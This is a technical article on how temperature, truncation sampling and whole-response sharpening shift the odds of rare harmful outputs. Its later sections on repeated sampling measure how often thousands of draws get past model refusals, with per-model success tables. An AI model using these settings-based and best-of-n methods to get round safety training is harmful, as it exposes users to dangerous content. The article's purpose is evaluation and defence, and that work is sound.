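*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that typical default temperatures run from 0.6 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) to 1.0 (the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs), which covers much of this range. At 0.6 the probability of complying would be about 2 in 10 million, roughly 460 times lower than at 1.0.

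Most rare responses depend on more than one token, and the section "How temperature changes the probability of whole responses" deals with those.

### A tail of thousands of tokens

The table assumes that the model has only two options. A real vocabulary also has a long tail of low-probability tokens, and temperature affects them as a group. If $m$ tokens share a total probability $q$ equally and one other token holds the rest, the odds of drawing a tail token are

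$$m^{\,1-1/T}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/T}$$

The first factor depends on $m$, the number of tokens in the tail, and grows with $m$ when the temperature is above 1. The second factor is the ordinary odds rule.

| Temperature | 1% on one other token | 1% shared by 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 91% |

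At temperature 2, each of the 10,000 tail tokens is only a thousandth as likely as the leading token, but together they are ten times as likely. In the rainbow example, the tokens outside the top six had about 0.1% of the probability at temperature 1 and 46% at temperature 3.

A tail like this also changes how temperature affects the refusal. Suppose that, at temperature 1, the first token begins a refusal with probability 98.99% and a harmful answer with probability 0.01%, while 10,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 1%. As the temperature rises, the probability of the harmful answer climbs to only about 0.11%, near $T = 1.6$, and then falls because the irrelevant tokens' share grows. At temperature 2 it is 0.09%, compared with 1% in the two-token case, and most of the refusal's probability has moved to the irrelevant tokens.

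In *Top-nσ*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) plotted the logits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that most tokens are in a low-probability tail whose logits follow a bell curve, which they call the noisy region. A few informative tokens have logits far above this region and hold most of the probability. The highest logit was typically more than 10 standard deviations above the mean.

These figures allow a rough estimate. If $V$ noisy logits have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading logit lies $d$ standard deviations above their mean, the odds of a noisy token against the leading one are about

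$$V\,e^{\sigma^2/2T^2 \,-\, d\sigma/T}$$

Tang and colleagues use $\sigma = 1.9$ as a typical value. With that value, 128,000 tokens and $d = 10$, the noisy region's share of the probability is 0.4% at temperature 1, 14% at 1.3, 47% at 1.5 and 94% at 2. The crude example with 10,000 equal tokens gave similar results.

### Why text breaks down abruptly

Even if the tail of unlikely tokens has little probability at each step, a long response will probably include some of them. If these tokens have total probability $t$ at every step, a response of $L$ tokens contains none of them with probability $(1-t)^L$. With the 3% and 500 tokens in Aboulalaâ's example, that is $0.97^{500}$, or about 1 in 4 million, and a response contains 15 unlikely tokens on average. For 90% of 500-token responses to contain none, $t$ would have to be about 0.02%.

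Temperature changes $t$, and the effect of that change is larger in longer responses. With the tail of 10,000 tokens described above, a 500-token response contains at least one tail token 1.4% of the time at temperature 0.7, 15% at 0.8, 66% at 0.9 and 99% at 1.

Sampling one unlikely token can raise the probability of sampling more. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that GPT-2 assigned lower probability to text sampled from it at temperature 1 without truncation than to human writing. The paper attributes this to unlikely tokens creating contexts from which the model has difficulty returning to normal text. A flatter distribution at the next step then makes further unlikely tokens more probable.

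La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six scored lower because the share of responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, not because they gave more wrong answers. For three of the six, including Llama-3.1-8B, the responses that finished at 1.3 were about as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions.

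La Rosa ran three models up to temperature 2. All three eventually collapsed, each at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on grade-school mathematics, where answers are about half as long. This would be expected if the effect of temperature accumulates over tokens. The main MMLU-Pro results come from only 50 questions, all about business, but on a second set drawn from all 14 subject categories, Llama-3.1-8B again dropped much more than the other two models tested.

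Training also affects the size of the collapse. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share the same base model, but Hermes lost 19 points and Llama lost 38. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) suggests that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, concentrates probability on the expected answer and leaves less for temperature to spread. Two instruction-tuned models in that study kept their arithmetic accuracy up to temperature 1, while a base model's accuracy fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. This is weak evidence because the study tested only one base model, and its accuracy was low to begin with. Instruction tuning also doesn't always prevent a collapse, since La Rosa's fragile models were all instruction-tuned.

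Some researchers think that the breakdown is a phase transition, like ice melting. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) cites evidence for this from Nakaishi and colleagues but found no apparent critical temperature in a simpler artificial language. Accumulation can make the change look sudden even without a critical temperature.

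### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Every truncation rule picks a candidate set $A$ and rescales the probabilities of the tokens in it:

$$\tilde P(v) = \frac{P(v)}{P(A)} \quad \text{for } v \text{ in } A$$

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Common setting |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The $k$ most probable | 40 or 50 |
| Top-p | The smallest top-ranked set with total probability at least $p$ | 0.9 or 0.95 |
| Min-p | Those with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability | 0.05 or 0.1 |
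| Top-nσ | Those with a logit within $n$ standard deviations of the highest | 1 |

Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p because no fixed $k$ suits every position. After "The capital of France is", one token holds nearly all the probability, but top-k with $k = 50$ still keeps 49 bad candidates. At the start of a story, the same $k$ may exclude hundreds of good ones. Top-p keeps few tokens in the first case and many in the second.

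But top-p works poorly at high temperatures. In the rainbow example at temperature 3, it takes many tokens to reach 90%, so "water" and "moisture" stay in, with 3% to 4% each. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets its cutoff at a tenth of the top token's probability, which is 34.4% here. Only "light" and "sunlight" pass, with 81% and 19% after rescaling.

Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced min-p, found that it also preserved accuracy. On grade-school mathematics at temperature 1.5, the model Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p, 0.7% with top-p and 0% without truncation. At temperature 0.7, however, top-p scored slightly higher than min-p, at 36.1% versus 35.2%.

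La Rosa found the same dependence on temperature across models. Among six models that kept their accuracy, no truncation rule clearly beat plain sampling at temperatures 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but there were so few questions that the true gain could be as large as 9 points. At 1.3, every rule helped the fragile models, and the best rule for each model restored its accuracy to within 6 points of its level at 0.7.

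### Temperature before or after truncation

Software can apply temperature and truncation in either order, and for top-p and min-p the order changes which tokens remain. In the example with 10,000 tail tokens, the leading token has 99% of the probability at temperature 1, so top-p at 0.9 keeps only that token. If the software truncates first, the tail tokens stay excluded at any temperature it applies afterward. If it applies temperature 2 first, the leading token's probability drops to 9%, and top-p also keeps about 8,900 tail tokens to reach 90%.

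Min-p is less sensitive to the order in which temperature and truncation are applied. At temperature 2, each tail token in the example has a thousandth of the leading token's probability, far below a cutoff of one tenth, so min-p keeps only the leading token in either order.

Top-k keeps the same tokens whether temperature is applied before or after truncation, because temperature doesn't change their ranking. Tang and colleagues prove that top-nσ has the same property. Dividing all logits by $T$ scales both the standard deviation and each token's distance from the highest logit by $1/T$, so every token stays on the same side of the cutoff.

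Hugging Face's Transformers library and the serving programs vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncating by default, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, truncates first. The same model with the same temperature and $p$ can therefore draw from different sets of tokens in different programs. La Rosa found that reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. The difference can be much larger at temperatures above 1.

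### A test on long outputs

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (November 2026) tested 29 open-weight models with 1 billion to 122 billion parameters. The tasks included writing long stories, solving mathematics problems and finding facts in texts of up to a million tokens. The clearest results come from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix real software problems and its changes must pass the project's own tests. The study applied temperature before truncation unless stated otherwise.

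The first two columns of numbers below give the median number of tokens that each rule kept per step when ten models wrote long stories. The last two give the share of 100 software problems that Qwen3.5-9B solved.

| Rule | Tokens kept, $T=1$ | Tokens kept, $T=2$ | Solved, $T=1$ | Solved, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | all | all | 34% | 0% |
| Top-k, 50 | 51 | 51 | 37% | 0% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 | 36% | 0% |
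| Min-p, 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 35% | 16% |
| Top-nσ, 1 | 1 | 1 | 36% | 51% |

The choice of truncation rule hardly mattered at temperature 1 but made a large difference at temperature 2. On 100 new problems at temperature 2, the agent solved 46%, 62% and 53% with top-nσ across three sizes of Qwen3.5, and none with top-p at any size. Three of the researchers had also helped develop min-p, but the clear winner was top-nσ, which another group developed.

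The agents failed because a single stray character can make a shell command unreadable. Across the three Qwen models at temperature 1.5, agents produced an average of 15 malformed commands per attempt with top-k, 6.6 with top-p, and 0.08 with top-nσ.

Top-k sampling keeps the same candidates at any temperature, but 50 candidates are too many when the model is nearly certain. If the leading token has 99% of the probability and 49 others share the remaining 1% equally, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 gives those 49 tokens a combined 41%.

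Roush and colleagues tested the cause directly by choosing the candidates at temperature 1 and applying the higher temperature afterward. A language model graded the resulting stories from 1 to 10. At temperature 3, min-p's score rose from 1.1 with the usual order to 4.6, the same as at temperature 1. Top-p's score rose only from 1.0 to 2.6, compared with 4.7 at temperature 1, and top-k's did not recover at all. At temperature 1, top-p kept a median of two tokens, but it kept very large sets at some uncertain steps, and the average in the ten-model stories was 73.

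Across 133 combinations of rule, setting and temperature, quality tended to fall as the typical number of tokens kept per step rose (rank correlation −0.77). No combination that typically kept more than about 100 tokens per step was usable.

One large model, Gemma-4-31B, was an exception. It solved about half the software problems at temperature 1.5 under every rule, and in long stories top-p still kept a median of one token. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap on Gemma's logits keeps its distribution peaked, but they did not test this. They could not test closed models, whose providers control the sampler, and they used only one agent program. Temperature 2 is well above normal defaults, so the study mainly explains what goes wrong when someone raises the temperature, perhaps to get more varied candidates for best-of-n selection.

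### What truncation removes and what it keeps

In the two-token version of the running example, top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 delete the token that begins the harmful answer, but top-k with $k = 50$ keeps it because it ranks second.

Truncation can also remove tokens that are not very rare. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, prove that top-p with any $p$ above one half makes a token certain exactly when its probability reaches $p$. Plain sampling can always break out of a repetition loop, but in their tests top-p at 0.9 made escape impossible in 71% to 100% of the repeated passages. Roush and colleagues found a similar pattern when they forced models to write 16,000 tokens at temperature 1. Plain sampling ended in a loop 41% of the time, while most of the truncation rules did so at least 95% of the time.

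The same theorem applies to refusals. If a model begins a refusal with probability 90% and a harmful answer with probability 10%, top-p at 0.9 makes it refuse every time. Applying a temperature of 0.7 first lowers the refusal probability needed for this from 90% to 82.3%. A safety test with both settings could therefore find no harmful responses from a model that would comply on more than one try in six without them. Anyone who can change the settings can still get those responses.

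Truncation also removes good tokens. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) used five open models to test whether each truncation rule would have allowed the tokens that human writers chose in fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. Top-k with $k = 10$ excluded 18% of the human tokens, and top-k with $k = 50$ and top-p at 0.9 each excluded about 8%. In a separate analysis with GPT-2, most of the excluded tokens belonged to content words, such as nouns and verbs.

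Garcés Arias and colleagues found that people chose tokens from the tail that truncation removes about as often as the models predicted. This partly conflicts with Holtzman and colleagues, who described the tail as unreliable because its tens of thousands of tokens together get too much probability. They can both be partly right, since a model may give the tail about the right total probability but put much of it on the wrong tokens.

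*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that deleting tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could occur at that point in real text. This guarantee applies to single tokens and does not ensure that the text is true or safe, since instructions for making a poison can consist entirely of ordinary words in an ordinary order.

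Suppose a harmful response requires four unusual choices and all its other tokens are certain. At each choice, the harmful token has probability 10%, the leading token has 85%, and thousands of others share the remaining 5%. The response then has probability $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000, as in the running example. Top-k, top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 all keep every token in the response because none is rare on its own. Top-p and min-p also make the response slightly more likely, because removing the other 5% at each choice raises the harmful token's probability to 10.5% and the whole response's to 1.2 in 10,000.

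At a temperature of 0.7, this harmful response is possible only if the program truncates before it applies temperature. In that order, the harmful token remains available at each choice, with a 4.5% chance of being sampled, and the response appears about 4 times in a million. If the program applies temperature first, the leading token's probability rises to 95% at each choice, top-p at 0.9 removes every other token, and the response has probability zero.

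## How temperature changes the probability of whole responses

Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the odds between any two possible next tokens, but it generally does not square the odds between two whole responses. A rare harmful response can nearly vanish when one of these sets of odds is squared and become common when the other is.

### Normalising at every step or only once

Let $y$ be a response of $L$ tokens, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ everything before that. Sampling each token at temperature $T$ gives the response the probability

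$$P_T(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_v P(v \mid y_{<t})^{1/T}}$$

The power distribution with exponent $\alpha$ instead raises the probability of each whole response to a power and then normalises:

$$P_\alpha(y) = \frac{P(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} P(y')^\alpha}$$

When $\alpha = 1/T$, the power distribution and token temperature give each response the same numerator. The power distribution divides every numerator by the same number, so it raises the odds between any two responses to exactly the power $\alpha$. Token temperature divides by a separate sum at each step, and those sums depend on the tokens already chosen, so two responses usually have different divisors.

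*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) calls token temperature "myopic" because it adjusts only the next token's probabilities. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that applying temperature to each token differs from applying it to whole responses. In its example, a model writes two tokens, each either a or b. The response ab has probability 0.40, ba and bb have 0.25 each, and aa never occurs. These probabilities add up to 0.90, but rescaling them to add up to 1 doesn't affect the comparison. The table shows how often each first token appears.

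| First token | No sharpening | Token temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 44% | 39% | 56% |
| b | 56% | 61% | 44% |

Token temperature squares the total probabilities, 0.40 for a and 0.50 for b, so b is more likely. The power distribution squares the probability of each response before adding, which gives $0.40^2 = 0.16$ for a and $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$ for b, so a is more likely.

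### The effect of varied continuations

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, found the exact size of the gap for any two tokens. Let $q_a(z)$ be the probability of continuation $z$ once the model has chosen token $a$. Under the power distribution, the responses that begin with $a$ have a total weight of

$$\sum_z \big(P(a)\,q_a(z)\big)^\alpha = P(a)^\alpha \sum_z q_a(z)^\alpha$$

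Token temperature gives $a$ the weight $P(a)^\alpha$ alone. The extra factor is easier to read as an effective number of continuations,

$$N_a = \Big(\sum_z q_a(z)^\alpha\Big)^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$$

which equals $m$ when $m$ continuations are equally likely. (Its logarithm is the Rényi entropy, the quantity that Tomihari and Sato use.) The odds of $a$ against $b$ under the power distribution are then the odds under token temperature multiplied by

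$$\left(\frac{N_b}{N_a}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

In Karan and Du's example, a has one continuation and b has two, so the factor is 2, which raises the odds from 0.64 to 1.28.

The power distribution therefore penalises a token whose continuations are varied, even if all of them are good. A sampler that uses only next-token probabilities cannot reproduce this effect, because it has no information about what would follow each token.

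### How sharpening changes the probability of a set

Take any set $S$ of responses, such as all the harmful ones. Its probability under the power distribution satisfies

$$\log P_\alpha(S) = \log \sum_{y \in S} P(y)^\alpha - \log \sum_{y} P(y)^\alpha$$

The derivative of $P(y)^\alpha$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $P(y)^\alpha \log P(y)$. Differentiating each term on the right therefore gives an average of $\log P(y)$, and the result is

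$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P_\alpha(S) = \big(\text{average } \log P \text{ in } S\big) - \big(\text{average } \log P \text{ over all responses}\big)$$

Sharpening makes harm more common if the harmful responses have a higher average log probability than responses in general, with both averages taken under the sharpened probabilities at the current $\alpha$. This can happen even when the total probability of harm is tiny, because the condition depends on how probable each wording is.

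Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derived an equivalent rule for correct answers. If $\delta$ is the average log probability inside the set minus the average outside it, then

$$\frac{dP_\alpha(S)}{d\alpha} = P_\alpha(S)\,\big(1-P_\alpha(S)\big)\,\delta$$

Equivalently, the log odds of the set change at the rate $\delta$.

### A rare harm that moves in opposite directions

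Suppose a model has a 0.001 probability of complying with a harmful request, and always complies in the same words. It refuses with probability 0.999, using one of 10,000 equally likely wordings. The first token determines whether the model complies, and each refusal then involves four successive choices, each among ten equally likely tokens.

Token temperature changes the probabilities only at the first choice, because ten equally likely tokens stay equally likely at any temperature. At $T = 0.5$, the odds of complying fall from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

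Under the power distribution with $\alpha = 2$, the compliant response has weight $0.001^2 = 10^{-6}$. Each refusal has weight $0.0000999^2$, or about $10^{-8}$, so the 10,000 refusals have a total weight of about $10^{-4}$. The probability of complying is therefore about 1%, ten times what it was without sharpening.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Complies, token temperature $1/\alpha$ | Complies, power distribution |
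|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 9% |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 50% |
| 6 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 99% |

The compliant wording is ten times as probable as any single refusal, so $\delta = \log 10$ and each increase of 1 in $\alpha$ multiplies the odds of complying by ten. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, sampling from the power distribution always returns the most probable response, which is the harmful one, while greedy decoding always refuses.

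The two ways of flattening also have opposite effects on the probability of complying. Token temperature 2 raises it to 3.1%, while the power distribution with $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers it to 0.03%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that raising the temperature of a single distribution increases its entropy, a measure of how varied the outcomes are, but warns that this may fail when a language model applies temperature token by token. Here, token temperature 2 lowers the entropy from 9.21 to 9.06 nats because it moves 3% of the probability from 10,000 refusals to one compliant response.

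The result depends heavily on the number of wordings. The next table uses the running example, where the harm probability is 1 in 10,000 and the wordings within each group are equally likely.

| Harmful wordings | Harmless wordings | Harm at $\alpha = 2$ | Harm at $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion |

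If the first token decides between harmful and harmless, the probability of a harmful response at token temperature 0.5 is about 1 in 100 million in every row. A developer who knows only $p$ can't even predict whether the power distribution will raise or lower the probability.

The direction of the change can also reverse as $\alpha$ grows. Xiao and colleagues show that at large $\alpha$, $\delta$ depends only on the most probable response inside the set and the most probable one outside it. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely refusals. One stock harmful wording has probability 2 in 100,000, and 80,000 other harmful wordings have probability one in a billion each, so the total probability of harm is 1 in 10,000. Sharpening first makes the unusual harmful wordings much less likely, and the total falls to 2.8 in 100,000 near $\alpha = 1.4$. But the stock wording is twice as probable as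 any single refusal, so further sharpening raises the total back to its original level by $\alpha = 3.3$ and to 1% at $\alpha = 10$.

### Short answers and long answers

A detailed answer to a dangerous request can usually be worded in more than one way. It is also long, and each extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. If a 20-token refusal and a 300-token harmful answer both average $-0.3$ in log probability per token, their totals are $-6$ and $-90$, so whole-response sharpening would overwhelmingly favour the refusal.

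The dangerous case is when the harmful answer is short and the harmless answers are long and varied. If someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar, the harmful answer has one obvious wording, "Yes", while a careful warning can be worded in thousands of ways.

The preference for short responses also shows up in practice. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, fine-tuned models to match the power distribution. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short responses, but the instruction-tuned version did not. They attribute the difference to what the instruction-tuned version had learned about reasonable lengths.

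### When low token temperature raises harm

Ordinary software applies temperature to each token, and lowering it can also raise the probability of harm. At each step, a small drop in temperature makes a token more likely if its log probability is above the average for that step. A harmful token can therefore become more likely even when harmless tokens have most of the probability, as long as that probability is split among them.

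Suppose a model complies 20% of the time, always starting with the same token, and its refusals start with eight different tokens at 10% each. At temperature 0.5, the model complies 33% of the time. With greedy decoding, it complies every time, because the compliant opening is the most probable first token.

If a harmful response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 depends on a single token, that token can be the most likely one only if the harmless probability is split among more than 9,999 other tokens, which is hardly realistic. But a rare response can also result from several moderately unlikely choices. In the earlier example with four such choices, the harmful token had a probability of 10% each time and one harmless token had 85%. If 18 harmless tokens had 5% each instead, the harmful token would be the most likely at every choice.

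| Temperature | Harmful token at each choice | Whole harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 13% | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 11 in 10,000 |
| 0.25 | 47% | 4.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |

So low temperature does not always suppress rare harm, even without any special sampling method.

Refusals from at least two models look quite different from these examples. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B began 99.5% of its refusals with the token "I", and Qwen3-8B began 94.4% of its refusals with "I" or "As". Llama's other answers had more varied openings, and the most common were "The" (31%) and "To" (28%). These figures pool many questions, so they don't show how varied the openings are for any one prompt.

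Low temperature would tend to favour refusal with openings like these, even when "I" has probability 40% and two compliant openings have 30% each.

### Reasoning without further training

Researchers use whole-response sharpening mainly to improve reasoning without further training. They reason that a model often gives correct solutions a higher probability than incorrect ones, so favouring probable responses should raise accuracy.

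Sampling from the power distribution exactly is impractical because its denominator sums over every possible response. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution with an unknown denominator. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it at a low token temperature. It then replaces the current text $y$ with the new version $y'$ with probability

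$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(y')^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{P(y)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. The unknown denominator cancels. After ten such steps, the program adds the next block.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of a set of 500 competition problems with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at token temperature 0.25, 74.8% with $\alpha = 4$, and 78.5% after reinforcement learning on similar problems. Lowering the token temperature thus gave about three quarters of the gain from $\alpha = 4$ with much less computation, since Karan and Du estimate that their method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

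Later methods explore more widely. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start their rewrites where the model's uncertainty jumps, because rewriting from a random position usually changes only local details. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, run several copies with different exponents and let them exchange responses. With their method, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B matched some reported scores of frontier models.

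The benefit of power sampling is not consistent, however. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), it gave no improvement over standard sampling on 90 older problems from a mathematics competition, but raised accuracy from 9.6% to 13.8% on 30 newer ones. Across the competition problems, the share of responses ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that power sampling did worse than standard sampling in some comparisons.

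Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found a failure that works like the compliance example when they drew several responses and took the most common answer. Sharpening can make one very probable wrong solution overtake several moderately probable correct ones that had a higher combined probability before sharpening. It made the voted answers worse in seven of nine model-test combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also found that the same $\alpha$ changes some prompts' distributions far more than others.

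### What practical samplers reach

Talwar and colleagues argue that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In their tests, the samplers mostly kept the most probable candidates they found, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Best-of-n selection with the model's own log probability as the score gave much of the same benefit as the power samplers. On the competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.0% with best-of-n, using average log probability per token, and 76.9% with a leading power sampler.

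A practical sampler could return a rare harmful response far less often than its target distribution implies, because it can only return responses it finds. In the compliance example, the power distribution with $\alpha = 4$ gives compliance a probability of 50%. Karan and Du's program makes about 160 proposals for a response of maximum length. If it draws them at token temperature 0.25, each has at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of switching to compliance, so the program would return the harmful response less than 2 times in 10 billion.

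The gap could shrink if the proposals used a higher temperature or the program ran much longer. Training toward the power distribution might also shrink it. Tomihari and Sato show that the power distribution is the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is the original model's log probability of the response. But that training also learns from sampled responses, so it may miss a harmful wording that the model almost never produces.

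### Evidence on safety

No one appears to have published a measurement of how power sampling changes the rate of harmful responses. Its developers have tested it on mathematics, code, science questions and general helpfulness.

The closest evidence comes from older models without modern safety training. In *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022), lowering the token temperature made text from GPT-2 and CTRL less toxic. Beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable, produced relatively toxic and repetitive text in creative writing. These results are consistent with the possibility that favouring probable whole responses can increase harm while lowering the token temperature reduces it. But beam search does not sample from the power distribution, and the repetition may have contributed to the toxicity.

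In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of sharpening, training a model on the majority vote of its own answers. They found that this mostly amplified whichever behaviour was already dominant, refusal or compliance. A direct test of power sampling would need to compare it with token temperature on the same harmful requests, including some whose harmful answers are short.

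## Repeated sampling when one harmful response is enough

The probability of at least one harmful response in $n$ independent draws is $1-(1-p)^n$. In the running example, this is 1.0% after 100 draws, 9.5% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 46,000.

The probability of at least one harmful response rises nearly in a straight line at first, because each early draw adds about $p$, and the curve bends as $n$ approaches $1/p$. The probability of no harmful response is very close to $e^{-np}$, which depends only on the product $np$. A prompt with $p$ = 1 in a million therefore follows the same curve as one with $p$ = 1 in 10,000, but needs a hundred times as many draws to reach each point. For any small $p$, going from a 10% chance of harm to a 90% chance takes about 22 times as many draws. This factor is small compared with the variation in $p$ between prompts, which can be a factor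 of thousands.

### From one prompt to many

Safety tests use many prompts and report the share that produced at least one harmful response. Earlier experiments had given models many attempts at mathematics problems, or had made many attempts to get past models' safety training. In both cases, the share of problems or prompts on which every attempt had failed fell as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by about the same number. (Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to this share once it is small.) Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that the chance of every attempt failing on an individual problem or prompt fell exponentially, which is much faster, so the power law had to come from averaging across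 problems or prompts.

A prompt is clean if none of its $n$ responses is harmful. If $p$ is the probability that a single response to a prompt is harmful, then after $n$ attempts most prompts with $p$ far above $1/n$ have produced a harmful response, and most with $p$ far below $1/n$ are still clean. The share of clean prompts is therefore roughly the share with $p$ below $1/n$, and how fast it shrinks as $n$ grows depends on how many prompts have a very small $p$.

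The Beta distribution makes this exact. It is a flexible family of distributions for a number between 0 and 1, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^n$ gives the same form with $\beta+n$ in place of $\beta$, so the average of $(1-p)^n$ is a ratio of two normalising constants. That ratio simplifies to a product:

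$$\text{clean share} = \prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j} = \prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+j}\right)$$

The fraction $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+j)$ is the chance that the next response is harmful, given that the prompt has already produced $j$ harmless ones. It falls as $j$ grows because the prompts that are still clean tend to be those with a low $p$. Added up over $n$ attempts, these chances grow like $\alpha\log n$, so the product shrinks like $e^{-\alpha\log n}$, which is $n^{-\alpha}$. With the constant included,

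$$\text{clean share} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions.

The table below shows the share of prompts with at least one harmful response. The average harm probability is 1 in 10,000 in every column, but the probability varies more from prompt to prompt in columns further to the right.

| Attempts per prompt | Same $p$ for every prompt | Beta, $\alpha=0.5$ | Beta, $\alpha=0.2$ |
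|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 42% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 78% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 93% | 71% |

A test with 100 attempts per prompt could not tell these cases apart by this measure, yet at 100,000 attempts they are very different.

The "same $p$" column also applies when each of $n$ messages uses a fresh prompt drawn at random, because the probability of at least one harmful response then depends only on the average $p$. With $\alpha=0.2$, 10,000 messages on different prompts produce at least one harmful response 63% of the time, compared with 30% for 10,000 repeats of one randomly chosen prompt. The probability is lower for repeats because the chosen prompt is often one that hardly ever produces a harmful response.

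Nothing here depends on the Beta distribution in particular. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of $p$ behaves like $C\,p^{b-1}$ near zero, the clean share approaches

$$\int_0^\infty C\,p^{b-1}e^{-np}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,n^{-b}$$

and that, under mild conditions, a power law can arise in no other way. For the Beta distribution, $b=\alpha$.

The power law fails if no prompt has a very small $p$. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law predicts. Every prompt in the test had produced a harmful response within the sampling budget. The power law also fails if some prompts have $p=0$, since those prompts never produce a harmful response. An exact zero would have to come from something like truncation or a filter, but no feasible test could distinguish zero from one in a trillion.

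### Ten thousand samples per request

The table gives the results for all five models in the repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues. The experiment's 313 requests included one for help writing a deceptive email to get people's bank details.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, greedy | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
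| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

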